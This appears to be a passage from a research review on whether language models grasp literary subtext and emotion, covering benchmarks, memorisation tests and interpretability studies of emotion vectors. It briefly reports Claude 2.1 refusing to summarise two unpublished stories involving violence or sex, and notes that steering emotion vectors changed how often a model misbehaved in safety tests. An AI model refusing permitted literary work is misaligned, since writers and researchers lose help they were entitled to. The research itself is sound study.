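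Commercial models vary just as much. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that extracted the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, with 95.8% of it coming from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most attempts with other books yielded 10% or less. These are minimum figures, since a model may retain text that it doesn't reproduce.

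A model could learn the plot and standard interpretation of a recent novel from reviews, and repeat them without having memorised a sentence of the novel itself. *Beyond Math* (2024) points out that many tests of how well models understand characters use well-known novels, films and television shows, so high scores may depend a good deal on memory. Memory can also affect how a model handles unfamiliar books. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name in Chang and colleagues' test, the name tended to come from a book it knew well.

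### Unpublished stories

For a fairer test, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, collected 25 short stories that nine experienced writers had never put online. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers measured a small Llama model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a perfect predictor scores 1. The model scored 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the new stories.

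A story that a model has never seen can still have a familiar plot. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, required each story to pass five memory tests on each of six models. In one test, the model had to name the work from its opening, and in another it had to predict the ending from the title and a synopsis. The researchers kept stories whose endings followed the conventions of their genre, because a model could guess those endings without having seen the text.

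Subbiah and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarise the stories in about 400 words, and each writer judged the summaries of their own work. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. The table shows how often the writers gave a summary the top mark.

| What the writers judged | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the important plot points | 56% | 39% | 12% |
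| Gets the details right | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Is coherent and readable | 60% | 59% | 32% |
| Conveys themes or feelings the writer intended | 56% | 43% | 20% |

The writers found inaccuracies in more than half of each model's summaries. Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, and 62 of the 104 factual errors they found were about what a character had felt or done. In one story, a narrator on a mountain says "The cold settled into me", which was meant to imply that the narrator died there. The summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. In another, the narrator notices that a man called Arkady "looked nice" and feels "warm in the cheeks", but Claude didn't identify this as attraction. Subbiah and colleagues think Claude had assumed a more conventional relationship, which is the sort of mistake the surface claim predicts.

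The writers also marked 104 interpretations as unsupported by their stories. Llama made 70 of these and GPT-4 made 18. Llama's higher count may be partly because long stories exceeded its input limit, so it had to work from summaries of their parts.

The best summaries impressed the writers, one of whom said a summary "did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". The models can't have copied their interpretations from published criticism, because there was none of these stories, but a model could still have applied a familiar theme that happened to fit. Nobody asked other people to summarise the stories, so we don't know how many careful readers would have missed the death on the mountain.

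### Three readings of one passage

One writer said of a Claude summary that it had represented the "text" accurately but had missed or misread the "subtext". An invented passage shows the difference:

> Every Friday Nora bought two pears, one for herself and one for Tom, who liked his soft by Sunday. This week the stallholder had them in the bag before she reached the front of the queue. "And how is he?" he asked. "Oh, you know Tom," said Nora, and smiled. She ate both pears on the bus.

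- A keyword reading notices "liked" and "smiled" and concludes that Nora has had a pleasant trip to the market.
- A plot-level reading says that Nora collects her usual two pears, chats with the stallholder and eats both pears on the way home. All of this is correct.
- A reading of the subtext says that Tom won't be there on Sunday and that Nora doesn't want to tell the stallholder. Her answer would do whether Tom was well, ill or gone, and she eats his pear so that she doesn't have to take it home.

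The pears would still have been hard on Friday, so it is less likely that Nora was simply enjoying them. To use this clue, a reader has to remember from the first sentence that Tom liked his pears to be soft by Sunday, and ask why she didn't wait.

### Unreliable narrators

An unreliable narrator gives a mistaken account of events, often without knowing it, and readers have to work out what really happened. Ten of the 25 unpublished stories had such a narrator, and all three models scored slightly lower on those stories (GPT-4 got 3.28 out of 4 on them and 3.45 on the others). In one, a narrator who says he wants a "small, normal life" meets a woman and decides that she is just like him, then mentions that she loves travelling. GPT-4's summary repeated his mistake, saying that they shared a desire for a simple life.

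*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 817 short first-person texts, including fiction, blog posts and hotel reviews. Ten people with English degrees or in graduate study labelled three kinds of unreliability. Pairs of annotators agreed well before discussing their differences, with kappa from 0.71 to 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The table gives the best result from six models, none newer than early 2025. The score, macro F1, combines how many examples of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

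| What the reader has to notice | Possible labels | Best model score | Most that even guessing would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator hedges, rambles or admits to forgetting | 2 | 64 | 50 |
| Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator hasn't changed since an unreliable past | 3 | 36 | 33 |
| The narrator resembles a type, such as the naïf or the madman | 5 | 31 | 20 |

Brei and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the more abstract inferences that the later tasks require. Some of the fall comes from having more labels to choose from, but the second task is difficult even allowing for that, since the best model did little better than guessing. Surface cues help most in the first task. Phrases such as "maybe" and "it was so long ago" count as signs of unreliability by definition, and a program could find many of them with a word list.

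### Plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested the more basic ability to notice that a story contradicts itself. They had a language model change a fact in the later parts of old stories, including fairy tales, myths and legends. For example, if the opening says that a princess can't swim, the altered ending might have her swim across a lake. The main set has 207 stories with a contradiction and 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words. At least three people checked each altered story in this set.

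Most models did poorly, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all of them were close to guessing, and letting them reason longer before answering didn't help. The originals came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so the models may well have encountered them in training, which should have made the changes easier to spot. The results are fairly good evidence that models of early 2025 often lost track of facts over a few thousand words. People find the task tiring because they have to hold many details in memory.

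A model that loses track of facts will also miss subtext that depends on them. If several pages separated Tom's preference for soft pears from the bus ride, a model might summarise each scene correctly and never connect the two.

### Close reading and new metaphors

University literature courses teach close reading, in which students pick out stylistic features of a passage, such as a metaphor or unusual word order, and argue for what each contributes to the passage's meaning. For *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) collected 49 essays from an introductory course and turned the better ones into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. One language model extracted the right answers from the essays, and another wrote most of the wrong answers.

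The best of 19 models, Microsoft's Phi-4, got 69.7% of the questions right. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a sample of the questions and averaged 65.6%, with individual scores from 61.5% to 74.7%. Guessing would have scored about 25%.

Sui and colleagues emphasise that the best human score beat the best model score on 10 of the 11 types of question. But they compare the models with whichever of the three doctoral students did best on each type, and some types had very few questions. On one type, one student scored 75% and the other two scored zero. Overall, the best models and the students did about equally well. The students were most clearly ahead at identifying the type of stylistic feature in a passage, where they averaged 57% and the best model scored 49%. Two of the students found the format hard to get used to, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

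Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would think of a good interpretation by itself. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) had GPT-4 explain in its own words metaphors from Serbian poetry, translated into English. Judges who didn't know an AI model was involved preferred its explanations to college students' explanations. A literary critic also rated its readings of several new English poems as good or excellent.

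Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attributed much of the models' success with everyday metaphors to words shared by the two sentences in each pair. That explanation doesn't work here, because GPT-4 had no second sentence to compare. Still, college students are a fairly low standard for poetry, and the judgment on the English poems came from only one critic.

### Familiar interpretations and the words on the page

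All the models discussed so far are from 2025 or earlier. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, on open questions about language, logic and literature. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the 236 questions and an ideal answer to each, and six of these experts marked the models' answers. On the 222 questions used for the main comparison, Fable 5 earned 72% of the available marks, Gemini 64% and GPT-5.6 60%.

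These three models did worse on literary questions than on logic questions. Assessors gave them full credit on 73% of the individual skills that the logic questions tested, but on only 53% of those that the literary questions tested.

Some of the questions are hard because a model has been trained on so much writing about the work. One quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello has no suspicions at that point in the play, and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. A model that relied on what people usually write about Othello would explain his jealousy anyway. Foster and colleagues found that questions with false premises or altered wording often revealed that models had failed to check a familiar interpretation against the passage.

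Another question presented a soliloquy from *Hamlet* rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot and asked for an analysis of the change. The human assessors wanted an explanation of how the new style altered the speech's meaning and turned it into parody, and they gave none of the 17 models any marks. GPT-5.6 missed the parody and responded to the speech's despair, treating the passage as a possible expression of suicidal intent and offering crisis advice.

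The scores don't show how these models compare with human readers, because Foster and colleagues didn't give the questions to other people. Some questions are deliberately confusing, and a well-read person might also fail to give the answer the question's author wanted.

Foster and colleagues also compared two pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The pretrained models scored under 3%, and the instruction-following or chat versions scored 35% and 41%. The researchers conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to interpret language. If they are right, this would weaken Sutskever's argument, which is about what models learn from prediction. But pretrained models haven't learned to answer questions, and these two were also limited to shorter answers. They may have learned a great deal about Othello and still done badly on the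 exam.

### How readers' feelings change during a story

Another test of literary reading is whether a model can predict what a text makes people feel. In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided 39 literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, into seven parts each. After each part, students at a Beijing university rated how pleasant, activated and in control they felt, on scales from 1 to 9. The researchers collected 430 questionnaires from 81 people. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rated the same excerpts, also one part at a time, without seeing what came next.

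The researchers compared the models with two simple methods. One used only each part's position in the excerpt, since stories tend to become more exciting as they go on. The other averaged the published emotional ratings of the words in each part. The table shows how well each set of ratings followed the rises and falls in the readers' average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The figure for a typical reader compares one person with the average of the others.

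| Feeling | Typical reader | GPT-5.6 | Position only | Emotional words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant or pleasant | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Calm or activated | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Powerless or in control | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 | not available |

GPT-5.6 followed the readers' average better than a typical reader did. This doesn't make it a better reader, because individual reactions largely cancel out in an average, which favors a model that predicts the usual reaction. GPT-5.6 was less accurate on the ratings themselves, scoring the excerpts about 0.7 points less pleasant than people did. A formula combining position and emotional words came closer to the readers' actual ratings of pleasantness and activation than any of the models did.

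The comparison with the simple methods is more useful, and it counts against an explanation based only on emotional words. Su and colleagues removed from the readers' ratings whatever position and emotional words could predict. For the third scale, which had no usable word list, they removed only the effect of position. For all three models and all three feelings, the model's ratings still matched the right excerpt better than the other 38, by margins too large to be luck. So the models had picked up something specific to each excerpt.

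The models did less well in 41 harder places, where readers' pleasure clearly rose or fell but the emotional words suggested the opposite. They predicted the right direction in 61% to 68% of these, while guessing would get about half. With so few cases, the lower figure could be due to chance. The emotional word list was also a weak baseline. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors, which recovered unstated emotions surprisingly well, might have predicted better. The models may also have recognised some of the books, although they saw only the current and earlier parts of each excerpt.

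These ratings are predictions about readers, and they don't show that a model could explain why a passage was upsetting.

### Scoring a reading when critics disagree

To grade an interpretation, researchers have to decide what counts as a good one. Subbiah and colleagues relied on the writers, who knew what they had meant each story to convey. Wimsatt and Beardsley would object that a writer's intention doesn't determine what a story means. The writer who praised a summary for finding something new seems to have agreed with them in that case.

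An answer key based on experts has different problems. *KRISTEVA* takes its right answers from well-graded student essays, so a high score shows agreement with good students in an introductory course. The doctoral students agreed with one another only moderately (0.52 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two from Classics agreed with each other more than those from different departments did. Sui and colleagues accept that a passage may have several reasonable interpretations, and asked the course instructor to check that the wrong options were less reasonable than the right one.

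Sometimes the best answer is that a text is ambiguous. In one exchange from Foster and colleagues, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and gets the reply "Drop the lore man". The reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and an answer had to give both meanings to get full marks. DeepSeek R1's answer described the listener as impatient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's described the listener as eager. Both interpretations are possible, but the answers stated them with too much certainty.

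Marking open answers takes a lot of expert time, so researchers often use models as judges. Older models tended to mark too high. Claude 2.1 gave full marks for accuracy to 85% of the summaries of the unpublished stories, while the stories' writers gave full marks to 27%. *Poller* (2026), which used unpublished Chinese poems, found a similar gap. People gave a model's readings of the poems about 80 out of 100 for how they treated content, while every model judge gave at least 90.

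In Foster and colleagues' study, a newer judge, GPT-5.6, did better, ranking the 17 models almost exactly as the human assessors did. But its scores on individual questions differed from theirs by at least one point out of two about a fifth of the time, partly because GPT-5.6 and the assessors had marked different sets of answers. It is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular interpretation is right.

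A smaller judge, Qwen3 14B, made a worse mistake when it gave full marks to a model's wrong explanation of a joke. In the test question, Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's phone number, and he answers as if she meant his shirt, since "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. The model's explanation referred to a vinyl record that is not in the story.

Agreement between raters can also be misleading. *SAGE* (2026) reports over 94% agreement between raters for its system for rating literary quality. The ratings were nearly the same whether the model received the text or only information about the work. *SAGE* presents this as a sign of reliability, but ratings that hardly change without the text can't be evidence that the model read it.

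Critics who disagree about a text usually still agree on part of it. Brooks and Bateson found opposite feelings in Wordsworth's poem, but both understood that the girl had died. A scoring scheme can require the inferences that good readers share and accept any well-supported view on the rest. For the passage about Nora's pears, it could require a model to identify her answer to the stallholder as evasive. It could accept that Tom has died, that he has left her, or that they have quarrelled, as long as the model treats the question as open. It should reject a reading of the scene as a pleasant trip to the market.

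Even with such a scheme, agreement with experts shows that a model reached a defensible reading, but not how. The model might have learned that people who eat alone on buses in short stories are usually unhappy. A paired version of the story would help to show whether the model relied on that pattern or followed the story. If Tom got on at the next stop and cheerfully asked what had happened to his pear, a model that had followed the story should no longer answer that Nora was hiding his absence.

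## Measurements of emotion inside language models

Researchers can find out how a model reached an answer by examining the calculations that produced it. A transformer processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. Together, these lists make up the model's activity. If the activity shifts in the same way whenever a text is sad, whatever words convey the sadness, the model has an internal state that corresponds to sadness.

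### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest method compares averages. Researchers run the model on many happy texts and many sad ones, average the activity over each group, and subtract:

v = (average activity on happy texts) − (average activity on sad texts)

The result, v, is another list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing from sad to happy. To score a new text, researchers scale v to length 1, multiply each number in the text's activity h by the matching number in v, and add up the products. The total, written h·v, is higher when the activity lies further towards the happy end. A simple classifier that reads information from a model's activity in this way is called a probe.

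Suppose a model's activity consisted of just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for happy texts and (1, 1) for sad texts. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new text with activity (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along this direction, which is closer to the happy average of 3 than to the sad average of 1.

A score that tracks happiness doesn't show that the model uses it. A car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel, but pushing the needle up won't make the car go any further. Researchers therefore change the activity and see what happens to the output. There are three common ways to do this:

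- In steering, they add a multiple of the direction, h + αv. With α = 2, the activity (2.5, 4) becomes (4.5, 4).
- In ablation, they remove whatever lies along the direction, h − (h·v)v, which leaves (0, 4).
- In patching, they copy activity from one text into the model while it processes another.

If adding the happy direction makes the model's writing happier, and equally large changes in random directions don't, then the happy direction can influence the output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. But a large enough addition can have effects that never occur in ordinary use, so steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Ablation tests this better because it removes only activity that was already there.

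### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

The earliest well-known case is a unit that tracked approval in a network trained on Amazon reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) found that this unit alone could also classify film reviews from another website as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy. Using all the network's units raised accuracy only to 92.9%, so this one unit held nearly everything the network had retained about the reviewer's opinion.

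Fixing the unit's value, an early form of steering, changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote, so the evidence went beyond correlation. But it was only weak evidence against the surface claim, because the unit could have been a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant phrases. A method that counted sequences of up to three words did almost as well on the same film reviews, scoring 91.9%, and a similar method slightly outperformed the whole network on a large set of Yelp reviews.

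In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find a direction that represents sentiment in small transformers. They used template reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". The five directions they found were much alike, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

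Scores along this direction depended on how words were combined, not only on which words appeared. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" scored as negative in the first layers and as positive several layers later, after the model had combined them with "never" and "don't". Across 27 examples of negation, the score changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

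The models also relied on the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that one model had classified correctly and removed this direction from the model's activity. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Some of the information was unexpectedly located at punctuation marks. In one set of stories, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model then has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". Changing its activity only at the commas after the statements about parties affected the prediction about as much as changing it at the words in those statements. With enough irrelevant detail about hats and bicycles before the prediction, the full stops mattered more than the phrases they followed. The model had evidently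 stored a summary of each man's attitude at the punctuation and used it later, which is a small step towards keeping track of a character.

But a single direction for good and bad is a crude measure of feeling. Sadness and fear are both unpleasant, and someone replying to a friend needs to know which one the friend feels. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction could split into more specific ones, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that one direction may not capture everything.

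### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study comes from Anthropic, which could examine one of the most capable models of the time. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who experiences that emotion. This produced about 205,000 stories.

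They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they subtracted the average over all the emotions:

v(sad) = (average activity on sad stories) − (average activity across all emotions)

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as a character and a plot. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. The remainder is the emotion vector. The vector for "sad" raised the probability of tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

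Related emotions had similar vectors. The main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness. Another axis correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal, or intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising and think simple word vectors might show a similar one. The arrangement is therefore a useful check on the method but isn't evidence against the surface claim.

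To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against one another. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score high if they activated the "blissful" vector and low if they activated the "hostile" one.

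The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations at the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss.

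Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched that vector's original correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). Pleasant and hostile emotions had opposite effects, which would be unlikely if steering merely disturbed the model. Steering with some of the vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved in safety tests.

### A change of dose and other close comparisons

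The vectors also responded to messages that imply a feeling. For instance, "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together" activated the "sad" vector. But "passed away" is a strong surface cue, and another message includes "I feel terrible". A system that had learned only which words accompany which emotions might do about as well on these messages.

A much better test compares two messages that differ in only one digit. In the first, a user writes that they feel really great, have just taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol and have no pain left, then asks for help getting more. In the second, the tone is just as cheerful, but the dose is 8,000 mg, which is dangerous.

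Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference between the two versions in the early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was largest at the token just before the model's reply. Barenholtz recommended this kind of case because averaged word vectors can't explain it.

A defender of the surface claim could point out that the model has probably learned to associate "8000" and "Tylenol" with warnings about overdoses. But that association has to outweigh the positive phrases "really great" and "all my pain is gone", and the resulting internal state fits the danger to the user rather than the mood the user expresses. The emotion vectors also varied when the researchers changed the dose in a plainer message about back pain.

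Three further comparisons test whether the vectors only register nearby words.

In two versions of a prompt, a user says that their ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. The model's early layers processed the party description almost identically in both versions. In the late layers, the activity of the "happy" vector differed depending on how the marriage was going, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply.

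Sofroniew and colleagues tested negation by comparing users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they weren't. At the emotion word itself, the early layers responded similarly to both. By the late layers, the vector for that emotion had dropped almost to zero for users who said they weren't feeling it. This agrees with what Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment in much smaller models.

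In one test, the emotion vectors inside a language model tracked which person felt which emotion. In each of 16 short texts, two people felt different emotions and both were mentioned again later. Suppose Anna is furious but her friend is calm, and a later sentence refers to the friend as "her". In the early layers, the emotion vectors were barely active at that word. In later layers, the "calm" vector became active there, while the vector for Anna's anger stayed low. A list of the words in the text would include both "furious" and "calm" but wouldn't show who felt which.

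None of these comparisons tests whether a model can infer the emotions of two people in the same text. The texts about two people state both emotions outright, so the model only has to track who felt what. The Tylenol message requires an inference, but about only one person. The story of Daniel's watch would test this, because a reader has to work out what each character feels from what the other one did.

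Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and the emotion of the other person in the conversation. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so activity along one reveals little about activity along the other. This bears directly on the 2021 passage's claim that a model's text does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind. While Claude produces a reply, part of its activity corresponds to the user's emotion and another part to the emotion that suits the reply. The reply's emotional tone correlated more strongly with the vectors' activity just before the reply (r = 0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

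Most of this seems to come from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the pretrained version of the model and found similar patterns of activity, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. This similarity supports Sutskever's argument, since the pretrained version had learned only to predict text. On average, post-training made the assistant's states gloomier, more reflective and less playful.

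### No lasting mood

Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, so a character's grief can disappear from them during a description of the weather. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which speakers showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

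A model may not need a lasting state to follow a character. Attention heads can retrieve earlier information when it becomes relevant again, as they seem to do when the text returns to Anna's friend. In *The Cherry Orchard*, a model could leave Varya's hopes out of its current activity while other people are talking, then retrieve them when she starts looking through the luggage. Sofroniew and colleagues think such retrieval might explain their result, though a lasting state could also exist in a form their probes did not detect.

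In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on open Qwen and Llama models and could still detect the emotion of a user's message hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longer than joy and surprise. But a model answering an angry person tends to keep explaining and soothing, and a probe could detect the original anger from that. The result shows that the reply carries traces of the user's emotion, but the model need not have stayed in one emotional state.

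Their labels are another weakness, because a language model supplied them. One example message in the paper, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!", is labeled "sadness".

### What caused the feeling

Knowing that somebody is unhappy is only part of understanding their situation. A man whose dog has run away will be sad, but if he left the gate open he will probably feel guilty too. Appraisal theory explains the difference by how responsible he thinks he was.

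In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied ten open models using short accounts of emotional events. The writers had recorded what they felt and how they saw the event, including how pleasant it was and who was responsible. Probes could identify the writer's emotion well by the middle layers, and later layers added little.

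Patching gave the same result. Tak and colleagues copied activity from one account into the model while it processed another, to test whether the model would then give the first account's emotion. In a 16-layer Llama model, copying activity from early layers had no effect. When they copied it from about the tenth layer onwards, the model usually gave the first account's emotion.

Tak and colleagues then changed the model's representation of the appraisals. Strengthening the direction for personal responsibility moved its answers from sadness towards guilt, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence against the surface claim than a direction for sadness is, because responsibility depends on who did what. But they tried these changes on only one small model. They also left out every account whose emotion a model had got wrong, so their results show how models identify emotions correctly,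 but not how often they do.

### Texts without emotion words, and in other languages

The accounts that Tak and colleagues used often name the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* tested six small models on passages without such words, written by a clinical psychologist. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. The models could distinguish the emotional passages from neutral ones, and the paper examined what they did differently when the emotion words were missing.

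The same probe gave neutral passages with just as much sensory detail only a 4% average probability of being emotional, so the models weren't just responding to vivid writing. The emotion words were a shortcut, though. In the smallest model, disabling any one of 12 attention layers badly damaged its ability to name the emotion in passages without emotion words, but only one layer was that important when the words were present. In the larger models, hardly any single layer was essential for either kind of passage.

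One result favours the surface claim. In four of the six models, passages grouped more by whether they contained emotion words than by which emotion they conveyed. We would expect the opposite if the models represented grief the same way with or without emotion words. However, members of the public wrote the passages with emotion words, so the two sets probably also differed in style, which may explain the grouping.

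Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether emotion directions carry over from one kind of text to another. They found the directions using artificial sentences that express the same content with different emotions, then compared them with those from eight collections of human writing, including old German plays, Hindi short stories and French texts for children. The average direction for each emotion was much the same in every collection, with mean cosine similarities from 0.83 to 0.94.

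That rules out an explanation based only on English vocabulary. But probes using these directions identified the emotion of individual texts only 39% to 47% of the time. Averages can match closely even when many individual texts don't, so the models had a common scheme for emotions across languages but did not reliably identify the emotion of each passage.

### Circuits for an emotional tone

Most of the studies so far concern how models read emotion. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how they write it. The researchers collected everyday scenarios with good, neutral and bad outcomes, described without emotion words, and told a Llama model to respond to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They then took the model's internal activations for each response and subtracted the average over the six responses to the same event, which left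 a direction for each emotion.

When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction and added a direction instead, the model expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time on new scenarios. They then traced which neurons and attention heads produced these directions. A few in each layer accounted for most of the effect, and the researchers called the connected set an emotion circuit. Adjusting the circuits directly produced the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, slightly more often than telling the model which emotion to express.

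Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that the model has organised machinery for producing an angry or a sad tone. This is narrower than their conclusion that emotions in language models "are not mere surface reflections of training data". Every event appeared with all six emotions, so a direction that worked for "anger" carried no information about which events make people angry. A model could have excellent circuits for a sorrowful tone and still use that tone in response to events that are not sad.

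### Where probes and steering mislead

Later work suggests caution in interpreting features of a model's activity that seem to track emotions. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a feature for "boredom" promoted words about waiting, one for "excitement" promoted "festival" and "camping", and one for "confusion" promoted "street" and "sidewalk". These features responded to scenes in which people often have those feelings, as a surface cue would.

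The results also depend on which layer researchers examine. In a small model with 24 layers, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for different emotions were almost identical a quarter of the way through (average cosine similarity 0.96), well separated halfway through (0.36), and nearly identical again at the last layer. A researcher who looked only at the early layer or the last one could wrongly conclude that the model didn't distinguish emotions.

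Steering can also damage a model's output. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people judged steered texts without knowing how the researchers had produced them, and all agreed that the tone had changed as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger turned into garbled profanity. Such output shows that the steering direction is related to anger, but not much about how the model normally writes an angry character.

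Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used the most careful controls. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, they extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models and tested whether the models used them to classify tweets as positive or negative. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by more than nine points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one.

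That comparison is unfair, though, because a model's activity isn't spread evenly in all directions. Removing the emotion directions changed the activity far more than removing the random ones did. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion directions, so that both removals changed the activity by the same amount.

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy lost, smaller model | Accuracy lost, larger model |
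|---|---|---|
| All of the emotion directions | 9.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Part of them, matched to the random change | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Random directions | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

Most of the apparent effect came from the size of the change, but the rest was still larger than chance would explain. On film reviews, the matched effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Khan and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The emotion directions also overlapped heavily with an ordinary direction for positive and negative sentiment. Khan and colleagues therefore say they haven't established a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

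This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because both models are tiny compared with Claude and their task was only to tell praise from complaint, which doesn't require distinguishing specific emotions such as guilt and grief. But the result shows that a large effect from removing a direction means little until researchers have compared it with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere.

### What remains of the surface claim

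The measurements make the general claim that language models track only the surface of text very hard to believe of a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its internal activity differed between safe and dangerous doses despite the cheerful wording, and it represented two people's feelings separately. Changing emotion vectors changed its choices, so at least some of these states affect what it does.

A narrower version of the stochastic-parrot view is still possible: the model might represent feelings quite well but the events behind them poorly. An active "terrified" vector doesn't show that the model represents a failing liver or the reasons somebody would take so much Tylenol. The work on responsibility and guilt is some evidence against this narrower view, but it comes from one small model and short texts.

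The piano message could provide a more direct test. Researchers could check that the original activates vectors for grief and sympathy, and that the version in which the mother is still alive doesn't. Then they could remove those vectors and see whether the model stops offering condolences but can still say that the mother has died. If so, the model would have separate representations of the death and of the feeling, and would use both in its reply.

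### Why the intent claim survives

None of these results shows that a model has communicative intent. Claude's emotion vectors correspond to the emotion relevant to the next few words, and they work in much the same way for the assistant, the user and invented characters. When the model writes a threat for the villain of a thriller, its "angry" vector may help produce the words, but that wouldn't show that the model was threatening the reader. Similarly, a "loving" vector active before a condolence doesn't show that the model means the condolence. Bender and colleagues' own criterion is accountability, which lies outside the model.

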